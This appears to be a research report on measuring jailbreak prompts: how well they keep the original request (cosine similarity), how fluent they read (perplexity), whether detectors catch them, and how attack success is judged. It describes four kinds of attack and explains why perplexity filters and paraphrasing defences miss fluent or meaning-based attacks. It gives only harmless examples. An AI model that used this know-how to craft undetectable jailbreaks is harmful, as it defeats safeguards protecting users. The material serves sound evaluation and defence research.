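# Measuring the quality of jailbreak prompts: semantic similarity, fluency and the trade-off between them

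## Jailbreak prompts and what is measured about them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, it repeatedly assigns a probability to each token that could come next and picks one using those probabilities. The text used to train these models inevitably contains harmful material, so before release developers usually add safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this trained behaviour as a guardrail, and jailbreaking as the design of prompts that get past it.

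Guardrail strength varies widely between developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical tests on four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but it found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

Most jailbreak prompts start from a plain request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published by a consortium that produces shared benchmarks for AI systems, calls the original hazardous prompt the seed prompt and the transformed version the attack prompt. This report uses "original request" for the seed prompt and "jailbreak prompt" for the attack prompt.

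The benchmark relies on this pairing. Maple and colleagues sent 264 original requests, 24 for each of 11 categories of harm, to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They then sent jailbreak prompts made from the same requests, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because both sets of prompts came from the same requests, the change in wording probably explains the rise, provided that the scoring was about equally accurate for both. Two reviewers had picked the original requests partly for being short, direct and grammatically clear, so the baseline is usually a brief, ordinary text.

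Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, put the same relation in symbols. An attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful prompt and obtains the jailbreak prompt:

P_jailbreak = T(P_harmful)

Success depends on whether the model's answer to P_jailbreak fulfils the intent of P_harmful. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave P_jailbreak out of this comparison because T may have changed its surface form too much for it to be used to match intent. The definition therefore does not specify how much of the original request P_jailbreak must preserve.

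### Four kinds of attack

The appearance of the altered text matters most for measurement, so the table uses it to sort jailbreak prompts into four kinds. The examples use "Tell me how my neighbour makes her soup" as a harmless stand-in for the original request.

| Kind of attack | What the text looks like | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack | The original request word for word, plus machine-chosen tokens that are often unreadable | The soup question, then a run of unrelated word fragments and stray punctuation |
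| Framing attack | The original request inside a longer readable text, such as a story or a role | A page of dialogue between two cooks, one of whom asks the soup question |
| Rewriting attack | The request itself, reworded in ordinary language | "I would love to know what goes into the soup next door." |
| Encoding attack | The request in a changed form that the model can still decode | The soup question in Morse code |

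Published taxonomies classify jailbreaks in other ways. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) covers 17 methods and first separates them by whether they alter the original question, which methods in five of its six categories do. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), written with detection in mind, has seven families, including fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding and obfuscation. The MLCommons taxonomy groups attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards. It has four families, divided into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms, and each attack is assigned to exactly one mechanism. MLCommons (2026) defends this rule on the grounds that without it, annotators agree less often and comparisons between organisations become unstable.

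Other classifications differ most from the grouping here in how they treat encodings. Yi and colleagues define prompt rewriting as rewriting "in other natural or non-natural languages", which includes ciphers as well as paraphrases. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) also classes encoded prompts and puzzles as rewriting, because they change the surface form and keep the intent. This is a reasonable way to classify attackers' methods, but it is less useful for scoring text, because a paraphrase and a line of Morse code have almost nothing in common as text.

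These categories overlap somewhat. Some newer suffix methods aim to add readable text rather than gibberish. A translation into a rarely used language can be ordinary prose or something close to a code, depending on whether the reader speaks it. Many real prompts also combine techniques, for instance by wrapping a story around a reworded request.

Even so, the form of a prompt appears to affect how often models respond unsafely. In the MLCommons results, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct override commands and small perturbations of the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues caution that the low figure for encodings may have little to do with safety, because a model that cannot decode a prompt will answer harmlessly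 anyway.

### Four questions inside the word "quality"

When researchers call one jailbreak prompt better than another, they may mean that it stays closer to the meaning of the original request, reads more naturally, is harder to detect, or is more likely to produce a harmful answer. Each of these qualities has its own usual measure, and a prompt can score well on one and badly on another.

**Intent preservation.** Embedding similarity is the usual measure of whether a jailbreak prompt still asks for the same thing as the original request. An encoder, a trained model, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The score is most often cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain,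 Ahad and colleagues, 2026) measures semantic preservation across 114,000 prompts by their embedding similarity to the seed prompt. *Response Attack* (2025) uses cosine similarity under the name "semantic fidelity". It scores up to three variants of each prompt and reports the highest, so its figures describe a best case.

Similarity of this kind is a proxy for intent. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) instead uses a multiple-choice test in which GPT-4o picks, from a list of 22 harmful requests, the one closest in meaning to the jailbreak prompt. A correct pick counts as preserved intent. Mean accuracy was 86.59%, compared with about 4.5% for guessing. The test is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity, but it shows only that the request is recognisable among 22 candidates. A prompt could pass even if it had lost the details that made the request specific.

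*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs to a model's safety behaviour, shows how a prompt's wording and intent can differ. For each harmful prompt that once succeeded, it generates 29 variants. Of these, 19 keep the harmful intent but change the surface through paraphrase, translation, punctuation, capitals or spelling. Another five keep the original's structure but give it a benign purpose, and the last five reuse its alarming words in an innocent context. A measure that tracked intent perfectly would place every harmful variant close to the original and every benign one far from it. A measure that responds to shared vocabulary or layout would place some benign variants closer than some harmful ones.

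**Fluency.** Perplexity is the usual measure of how natural and grammatical a text reads. It is the exponential of the text's average surprise per token under a language model, so predictable text scores low. Perplexity is easy to apply because it needs no reference to the original request, but this also means that a fluent prompt on an unrelated topic would score just as well. Hossain and colleagues report perplexities of 24 to 39 for the output of their prompt generators, against 40 to 140 for two earlier methods.

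**Stealth**, a prompt's ability to escape detection, can only be measured against a specific detector. In practice, many researchers reuse perplexity. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for testing models, treats perplexity as a proxy for both "linguistic naturalness" and how hard a prompt is to detect, then sorts attacks into high, moderate and low stealthiness by perplexity alone. This inference holds for defences that filter on perplexity, and OpenRT's wording is limited to those, but it does not carry over to a classifier trained to recognise harmful meaning or to a human moderator.

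Some detection research treats fluency and stealth as separate properties. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests detectors on 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 benign prompts per model. Three of its five attack families were designed to stay fluent, and their perplexities overlap the range of ordinary text. The benign prompts were matched to them so that a detector could not succeed just by flagging odd-looking text. For part of the analysis, the detectors run at a threshold that wrongly flags about 10% of benign prompts. Stating the false-alarm rate gives "undetected" a definite meaning, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every prompt.

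**Harmful answers.** The last measure, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of attempts whose responses a judge counts as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defences, compares the options. Human evaluation is often the most faithful, but it is slow and expensive and commonly relies on a single annotator. Matching text patterns is cheap but highly unreliable. Language models scale better and capture more of the meaning, though many such judges do not take the original prompt into account.

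All of these judges make mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives an example of a clear refusal that a pattern-matching judge recorded as a successful jailbreak because the refusal contained none of the stock phrases on the judge's list. In another example, a language-model judge counted an off-topic, defensive reply as a success. Maple and colleagues compared their own panel of automated judges with human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. They advise against reading their unsafe-response rates as precise estimates.

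The "share of attempts" also hides a choice of unit. MLCommons divides the number of violating responses by the number of responses evaluated. Others count an original request as a success if any one of several responses to it passes the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this matters. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

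1 − (1 − p)^K

If a jailbreak prompt has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and roughly 60% for ninety, even though the prompt is equally effective in both cases.

### Who needs these measures

Benchmark builders need these measures first for quality control. MLCommons discards prompts whose transformation is invalid or incomplete and replaces them with others from the same category. Identifying those prompts requires checking whether each one still makes the original request. Whether the request is preserved also affects how the results should be interpreted. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to the plain requests, and Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or answered in forms that the automated judges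 could not decode.

Defenders measure prompts for a different reason. A filter or repair that works against strange wording may do nothing against a harmful meaning in good prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a defence that rewrites each incoming prompt several times, keeping its meaning, and then takes a vote over the model's responses. The rewriting is meant to destroy the adversarial part of the prompt, but it preserves an attack that lies in the meaning. Against such attacks, average attack success was 16.00% with the defence, 2.67 percentage points higher than without it, and the two most vulnerable models both did worse. A defender who knows only an attack's success rate cannot tell in advance whether such a defence is worth running.

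Researchers who compare attacks have mostly relied on attack success rate (ASR). Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that existing evaluations substantially overstated success compared with human judgement. This was partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so that it complies but produces little of use.

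Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four rarely used languages and tried them on three models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored the responses for specificity and convincingness. When they read the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 had only translated the request back into English. The models were small and the set of requests was short, so the exact figures may not generalise, but the attack ranked first of eight under the refusal-phrase judge and last under the language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more broadly that many published comparisons of success rates compare unlike quantities.

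The proposed remedies mostly add detail about responses and effort. Nguyen and colleagues want separate figures for the degree of compliance, the severity of the output, the resources spent and the sensitivity to settings. Xu and colleagues add stability across runs, transfer to other models, the effect on a model's internal states, and cost. These additions are sensible, but none measures how a prompt reads or how much of the original request it keeps. Hossain and colleagues start from that omission. They argue that a yes-or-no success rate misses the trade-off between preserving the meaning of a request, being harmful and avoiding detection, and that two prompts with the same recorded outcome may balance these very differently.

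## Similarity between the prompt and the original request

The average cosine similarity between jailbreak prompts and their original requests takes little compute to calculate, but it depends heavily on the encoder and on which texts the researchers compare, so values from different papers can be less comparable than they look. A high value also does not always mean that the prompt still asks for the same thing.

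### Computing the score

The encoder gives the original request an embedding r and the jailbreak prompt an embedding p with the same number of entries. Their cosine similarity is

cos(r, p) = (r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + r_d p_d) / (‖r‖ ‖p‖)

Here d is the number of entries in each list, and ‖r‖, the length of r, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product, which is the expression before the division sign, is large when both embeddings have large entries in the same positions. Dividing by the two lengths makes the result depend only on the embeddings' directions.

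Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives "Tell me how my neighbour makes her soup" the embedding (2, 1, 2) and gives a reworded version (2, 2, 1). Their dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and each has a Euclidean length of 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Another version, with the embedding (0, 3, 4), has length 5 and a dot product of 11 with the request, so its cosine is 11/15, or about 0.73. Researchers repeat this for every pair of request and prompt and usually report the mean.

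In principle the result can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, though Hossain and colleagues clip it to the range from 0 to 1.

### Choices behind the number

The choice of encoder alone can change the similarity score considerably. In *CoFiBreak*, a paper on the variety of automated attacks, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the same prompts with two current encoders. Pairs of prompts that shared a persuasion strategy but made different requests had a mean cosine of 0.347 with one encoder and 0.401 with the other. Pairs that shared both the strategy and the request had means of 0.717 and 0.684. The gap between the same request and a different one was therefore noticeably smaller with the second encoder.

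Older encoders differ even more. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested encoders on sentence pairs that human raters had placed at the bottom of a similarity scale. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them between 0.6 and 1. Song and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.6 for two prompts that make the same request in different ways. With an E5 encoder, that score would be at the low end of the range for unrelated sentences.

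Papers also differ in which texts they compare. *Response Attack* joins all the user's turns in a conversation and compares the result with the original request. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *CCJA*, compare an added prefix with an earlier version of that prefix, not with the original request. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* compares one template with another, using four similarity scores that range from 0.55 to 0.88 for the same set of texts. All three measurements are legitimate, but only the one in *Response Attack* concerns whether a prompt preserves the original request.

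The last choice is how to combine the scores of several variants of a prompt. If three variants score 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60, the mean is 0.74 and the best is 0.89. *Response Attack* reports the best of three for its own method, the best of up to five for one rival, and the score of a single prompt for each of two others. Taking the best score gives an advantage to methods with more attempts, so methods with the same typical fidelity can appear to differ. If scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of three will average about 0.08 above the mean and the best of five about 0.12 above it.

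### What added text does to the score

Many jailbreak prompts keep the request word for word and surround it with other text. A simple model shows how the added text affects the cosine. Many encoders compute a text's embedding by averaging one vector per token. If each token's vector did not depend on the surrounding text, a prompt's embedding would be a weighted average of the embeddings of its parts.

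Let r be the embedding of the original request and a the embedding of everything else, both scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine between them. If the request makes up a share w of the text, the prompt's embedding is

p = w r + (1 − w) a

The dot product of p with r is w + (1 − w)c, because r has a dot product of 1 with itself and c with a. The squared length of p is w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)c. Dividing the dot product by the length gives

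similarity = (w + (1 − w)c) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)c)

When a request is followed by an equal amount of unrelated text, w = 0.5 and c = 0, and the similarity is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71. If the request instead fills a tenth of a long text on a loosely related subject, with w = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the similarity is 0.55/√0.91, or 0.58. The table gives more values.

| Request's share of the prompt (w) | Unrelated surroundings (c = 0) | Loosely related (c = 0.5) | Closely related (c = 0.8) |
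|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0 (request deleted) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Every prompt in the first three rows contains the complete request, so the differences between those rows come entirely from dilution, not from lost intent.

In the bottom row, where a closely related text surrounds the request, deleting the request lowers the score only from 0.84 to 0.80. For a long prompt, the cosine therefore mostly reflects whether the surrounding text is on the right topic, and is a poor measure of whether the prompt contains a request.

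Real encoders differ from this model in several ways. Each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so a story around a request also changes the vectors of the request's own words. Token vectors differ in length, which gives some words more weight than their number suggests. Some encoders use the final token's vector instead of an average. Many smaller encoders discard everything beyond a fixed number of tokens, often 512, so a request near the end of a long prompt may be left out of the embedding.

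Unrelated texts rarely have a cosine of zero either. When the request makes up a tenth of a prompt and the rest is irrelevant, the model predicts a cosine of 0.75 between the request and the whole prompt if the encoder gives unrelated texts a cosine of c = 0.7, but 0.11 if c = 0. A long prompt can therefore have high similarity to the request because of the encoder, even if most of its text is unrelated.

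The model predicts that replacing a single word should hardly move an averaged embedding, whatever the new word means, because one word is a tiny share of the text. This prediction holds up well. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) tested it by swapping a word either for a synonym or for a random word. For example, one synonym version reads "Police treasure right relations with the business community", and the random version has "than" in place of "right". Averaged embeddings hardly separated the two kinds of swap. Embeddings from the final token separated them slightly after one swap, but after two swaps the scores for synonyms and for random words correlated at 0.92.

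### When the angle itself is unreliable

Cosine similarity assumes that the direction of an embedding carries the meaning and that its length does not matter. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this assumption can fail completely. They study linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

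For example, suppose film A has the vector (1, 1) and film B has (1, −1), which gives them a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 leaves all the dot products between users and films unchanged, and so all the predictions too. But the films are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Rescaling the second entry instead gives −0.8.

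Under one common training objective, all of these rescaled versions fit the data equally well. Steck and colleagues show that, in one case, an allowed rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A second common objective fixes the scale and so gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those are the best measure of meaning.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems but do not demonstrate this. One of their remedies is to train the model directly on cosine similarity, as developers of dedicated text encoders commonly do. The result therefore gives more reason for caution about embeddings taken from a general language model than about those from a purpose-built encoder.

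*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested which real encoders are at risk by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, using seven datasets with known labels for similarity, paraphrase or inference. The deciding factor was anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to vary mostly along a few directions. If one direction dominates, all embeddings point roughly the same way and all cosines are high. GPT-2, an early language model, is the extreme case. A single coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance in its embeddings, and random pairs of sentences have a mean cosine of 0.996.

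On the ten encoders with well-spread embeddings, no other simple measure improved on cosine by more than a trivial amount. On the nine with crowded embeddings, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. These alternatives compare the order of the entries or add up absolute differences, so a single very large coordinate cannot determine the result. When Parupudi removed the ten most dominant directions from the crowded embeddings, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely reduced the other measures' advantage over cosine, so the dominant directions probably caused it.

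The study yields a simple check for crowding, which is to embed a collection of texts, find the coordinate that varies most, and calculate its share of the total variance. Parupudi counts an encoder as crowded if that share exceeds 0.01. Running the check is safer than relying on how developers trained the encoder, because E5-Mistral was trained for cosine similarity and was still crowded. The study's texts were short and mostly English, so for scoring long jailbreak prompts, it is better to run the check on prompts of that length.

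Passing this check shows only that cosine is about as good as any simple comparison of an encoder's embeddings. Cosine still can't recover information that the encoder left out of them. Even on the well-spread encoders, cosine's average correlation with the labels was 0.602.

### Whether similar texts make the same request

The most favourable evidence for cosine similarity comes from Song and colleagues, who found that it depends much more on a prompt's request than on the strategy used to present it. They tested 50 harmful requests with two classifications of strategy and two encoders. Changing only the strategy lowered the mean cosine by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

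That suggests cosine similarity can detect when a prompt has changed the subject. It does not show whether cosine can separate two requests on the same subject, because requests drawn from a general collection mostly differ in topic. Prompts often lose the original intent by keeping the topic but dropping the harmful part.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The higher-rated attack already rejected replacements that lowered sentence similarity too far, which Morris and colleagues suspect explains its higher rating. At its original setting,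 however, this filter still let through many changes that people did not accept.

Morris and colleagues then set thresholds to match human judgement, using a cosine similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences and 0.9 between swapped words. They also added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets, while the attack's success rate fell from at least 85% to less than 14%. Much of the earlier success had depended on changes that altered the meaning.

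The word threshold, which compares the swapped words directly, caused more of the drop than the sentence threshold, which compares whole sentences. When Morris and colleagues removed only the sentence threshold, success rates on five datasets rose to between 22.9% and 45.0%. Removing only the word threshold raised them to between 52.9% and 87.1%. One would expect this difference if a sentence embedding dilutes small changes.

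The 0.98 threshold suits texts in which a few words have changed, so copying it into jailbreak research would be wrong. A prompt that repeats a request exactly and adds an equal amount of unrelated text would score 0.71 in the averaging model and fall below the threshold.

Evidence from one of the same attacks suggests that cosine similarity largely measures how many words have changed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the better-rated of the two attacks, compares the share of altered words with the cosine similarity between the original and altered texts. A straight line through the results explained 94% of the variation for classification tasks and 97% for inference tasks. The paper also warns that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences shorter than about 20 tokens. Original requests in jailbreak benchmarks are often that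 short.

#### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place. Cao tested nine encoders on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a close paraphrase and a negated version. Eight scored the negated version as closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. The results were more mixed on a larger dataset with ten encoders. The paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases among pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, but the negation was closer slightly more than half the time among pairs rated roughly equivalent.

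The problem is worse in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that funding "may be available". Inserting "not" gives a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98, while a harmless two-word change gives 0.96. A filter with a minimum of 0.98 would accept the reversal and reject the harmless edit. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same weakness in sentences as simple as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and tries to reduce it by further training encoders on negated and hedged examples.

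*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) suggests that encoders can represent negation at least partly, but that word overlap can hide this. In ordinary writing, a reversal keeps most of the original words, whereas a faithful restatement may keep almost none. Word overlap, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two texts, was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Without a control for overlap, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When overlap was controlled, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

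Negation does affect the encoders' output, but shared vocabulary usually affects it more. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing negation with meaningless insertions of the same number of tokens in the same places. Without such a control, a test of how well an encoder captures meaning may only measure word overlap.

Because of this bias, a jailbreak prompt that keeps the request's full intent but rewrites it in new vocabulary scores lower, while a prompt that repeats the request's words but asks how to prevent the harm may still score well. The measure is weakest on text like the benign variants in PatchBench, which reuse alarming words in innocent contexts.

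#### A changed object or role

Encoders handle a change of subject matter better than negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that place sounds and written descriptions in a shared space. In one model, negating a concept affected the text embedding only 0.12 times as much as replacing it did. The cosine similarity should therefore fall if a prompt swaps the request's main object for something quite different, provided the text is short enough for the object to matter.

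Swapped roles are harder to detect. "Tell my neighbour how I make soup" uses nearly the same words as "Tell me how my neighbour makes her soup", but asks for something else. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) groups such swaps with negation and with adjectives that move to a different noun, all edits that a single cosine threshold handles badly. Encoders can be trained to detect these edits, but, as the title indicates, the training makes retrieval generalise less well. Developers who build encoders for search have little reason to accept worse generalisation, so the encoders that jailbreak researchers borrow will probably keep the weakness.

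#### Encoded text

An encoding attack can preserve a request's intent perfectly even if an encoder cannot recognise it. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary test questions using a fixed, reversible rule. GPT-4.1 mini initially scored 0% on the rewritten questions. After training on rewritten text, it scored 90.0% on one science test, compared with 89.0% for the plain version. On a broader knowledge test, it still scored 9.7 percentage points lower on the rewritten questions than on the plain ones.

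Training changed only the model's ability to decode the text, which was equally recoverable before and after. Like the untrained model, an off-the-shelf encoder probably hasn't learned the encoding rule, and this probably explains a low cosine similarity between an encoded prompt and the request. If the rule is known, it is fairer to decode the prompt before comparing it with the request. Li and colleagues similarly convert model outputs back to plain text before scoring them, but they caution that reversibility alone does not guarantee that meaning is preserved. A prompt that no target model can decode contains the request only in a technical sense.

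### Other ways to judge intent

**Human rating** is the natural standard, but the ratings depend on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues asked people whether each altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. Their attack averaged 0.91 on a set of film reviews. Morris and colleagues tested the same attack on the same set but asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.37 out of 5, or about 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two studies attacked different classifiers, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, Morris and colleagues argue that people readily call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Raters of jailbreak prompts should therefore say whether the prompt still asks for the same thing.

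**Entailment classifiers** estimate whether one text follows from another. Unlike cosine similarity, entailment has a direction. This suits framing attacks, because a long story containing a request can imply that its writer wants the information, even though the request implies nothing about the story. These classifiers learn mainly from statements, so a researcher would first have to turn the request into one, such as "The writer wants to know how the neighbour makes her soup." Hossain and colleagues instead use an entailment classifier to estimate how openly harmful a prompt looks.

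Such classifiers can also be fragile. Jin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one built on BERT, a 2018 language encoder, from 89.4% to 4.0% by replacing fewer than a fifth of the words. Newer classifiers are probably more robust. But jailbreak prompts are texts that someone has altered on purpose, often by similar methods, so a classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences is a poor guide to its accuracy on jailbreak prompts.

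A language model can judge more directly whether a prompt preserves the original request. In *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), a model first identifies what a prompt is meant to obtain, then decides whether that includes the original intent. The prompt must keep the request's main nouns and actions, but it can use synonyms and change background details. *Jailbreak-R1* used about 7,000 of these decisions to train a much smaller model to make the same judgment with less computation.

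Separating the prompt's aim from its wording means that a long story no longer counts against a request inside it, as it does with cosine similarity. Under the rule, however, a prompt that only hints at the main object would fail even if every reader understood it, and a prompt that has lost an important detail could pass if the judge treated that detail as background. The small model can also learn the larger one's mistakes, and a yes-or-no verdict hides borderline cases. The multiple-choice test in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* avoids the rule about nouns, but it is easy to pass if the wrong answers on its list are easy to rule out.

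A prompt can be faithful to the original request and still receive an irrelevant answer, so judging the response's relevance cannot replace any of these methods.

Researchers can test a judge before they rely on it. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) hides one altered sentence in a longer document to test language models that score similarity. The alteration may be a negation, a swap of "and" and "or", or a name replaced by another of the same type. The same design would suit jailbreak prompts and would also work for cosine similarity. For each original request, a benchmark builder could write faithful rewordings and near misses of similar length, place them in the same surrounding text, and publish both sets of scores. If the two sets overlap heavily, an average similarity of 0.8 does not show that the prompts kept their intent.

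## Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a prompt is to a language model. Unlike cosine similarity, it does not compare the prompt with the original request. Predictable text is often fluent, so perplexity works reasonably well for comparing ordinary prose of similar length. However, it also changes with length, repetition, punctuation and rare words, and researchers have hardly tested it against human ratings of jailbreak prompts.

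### From token probabilities to a score

The scoring model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A token's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprise of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has about 9. For a text of n tokens, Yi and colleagues give the formula

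PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

The formula averages the surprise over all tokens and then takes the exponential, which turns the average into a number of options. If every token had a probability of 1/k, the perplexity would be exactly k. A perplexity of 20 therefore means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

Other papers write the same quantity differently. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, define it as the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) uses base 2 for both the logarithm and the exponent, which gives the same result. Some papers report the logarithm of perplexity instead, so a value of 6 in one paper can correspond to 403 in another.

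Suppose a plain request has 20 tokens with 3 nats of surprise each. A suffix attack adds 20 unusual tokens at 9 nats each, and a longer version surrounds both with 160 fluent tokens at 3 nats each.

| Text scored | Tokens | Total surprise (nats) | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 20 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Request and odd tokens | 40 | 240 | 6 | 403 |
| Request, odd tokens and 160 fluent tokens | 200 | 720 | 3.6 | 37 |
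| Odd tokens alone | 20 | 180 | 9 | 8,103 |

The 200-token prompt contains every one of the odd tokens, but its perplexity is less than twice that of the plain request.

### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity limits this dilution by scoring short stretches of the text separately. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) divides a prompt into contiguous chunks, with a window size of 10, and treats the prompt as suspicious if any chunk scores too high. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same method, which averages the tokens' log-likelihoods within each window and compares the most extreme average with a threshold.

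In the 200-token example, the run of 20 odd tokens always contains at least one complete ten-token window, wherever the windows begin. The highest windowed perplexity is therefore about 8,100, regardless of how much fluent text surrounds the run. Longer windows dilute the odd tokens again. A 20-token window of half odd and half fluent tokens has a perplexity of 403, and a 100-token window that contains the whole run has a perplexity of only 67.

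Short windows are more sensitive to unusual but harmless words. One unusual name with a surprise of 13 nats, among nine ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, gives its window a perplexity of 55. In an otherwise ordinary 200-token text, the same name would raise the overall perplexity only from 20 to 21. Long texts also have more windows, so their highest window score tends to be higher even if the writing is no worse. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity.

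A window with high perplexity does not reliably show which part of a prompt a machine generated. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, only 17–46% of the windowed-perplexity alarms fell inside the adversarial suffix. Many of those suffixes came from methods designed to keep them fluent, so they had no run of very surprising tokens to raise a window's perplexity.

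### Why figures from different papers are hard to compare

Reported perplexities for ordinary human writing vary widely. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, report 17.1 for a collection of web pages and 56.9 for shorter texts from another standard collection. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) gives 23.69 for its human reference text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, report means of 169 and 412 for two selections from the same set of Wikipedia passages. A jailbreak prompt with a perplexity of 100 could look unusually fluent or unusually odd, depending on which of these figures it is compared with.

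**The scoring model** is the most obvious source of variation. Yi and colleagues note that attack papers usually score prompts with the target model, while defence papers more often use one common model. Scoring with the target model gives the same prompt a different perplexity for each target. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* avoids this by scoring every prompt with GPT-2.

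Corbo and colleagues chose a much simpler scorer, which predicts each token from the previous four and was trained only on English novels. They reasoned that large models learn from a mixture of languages, slang and code, which can distort their scores for ordinary English. Scorers based on counts of word pairs are even simpler. But a scorer that uses only a few words of context cannot penalise a sentence for contradicting an earlier paragraph, and one trained on novels may assign low probabilities to technical language.

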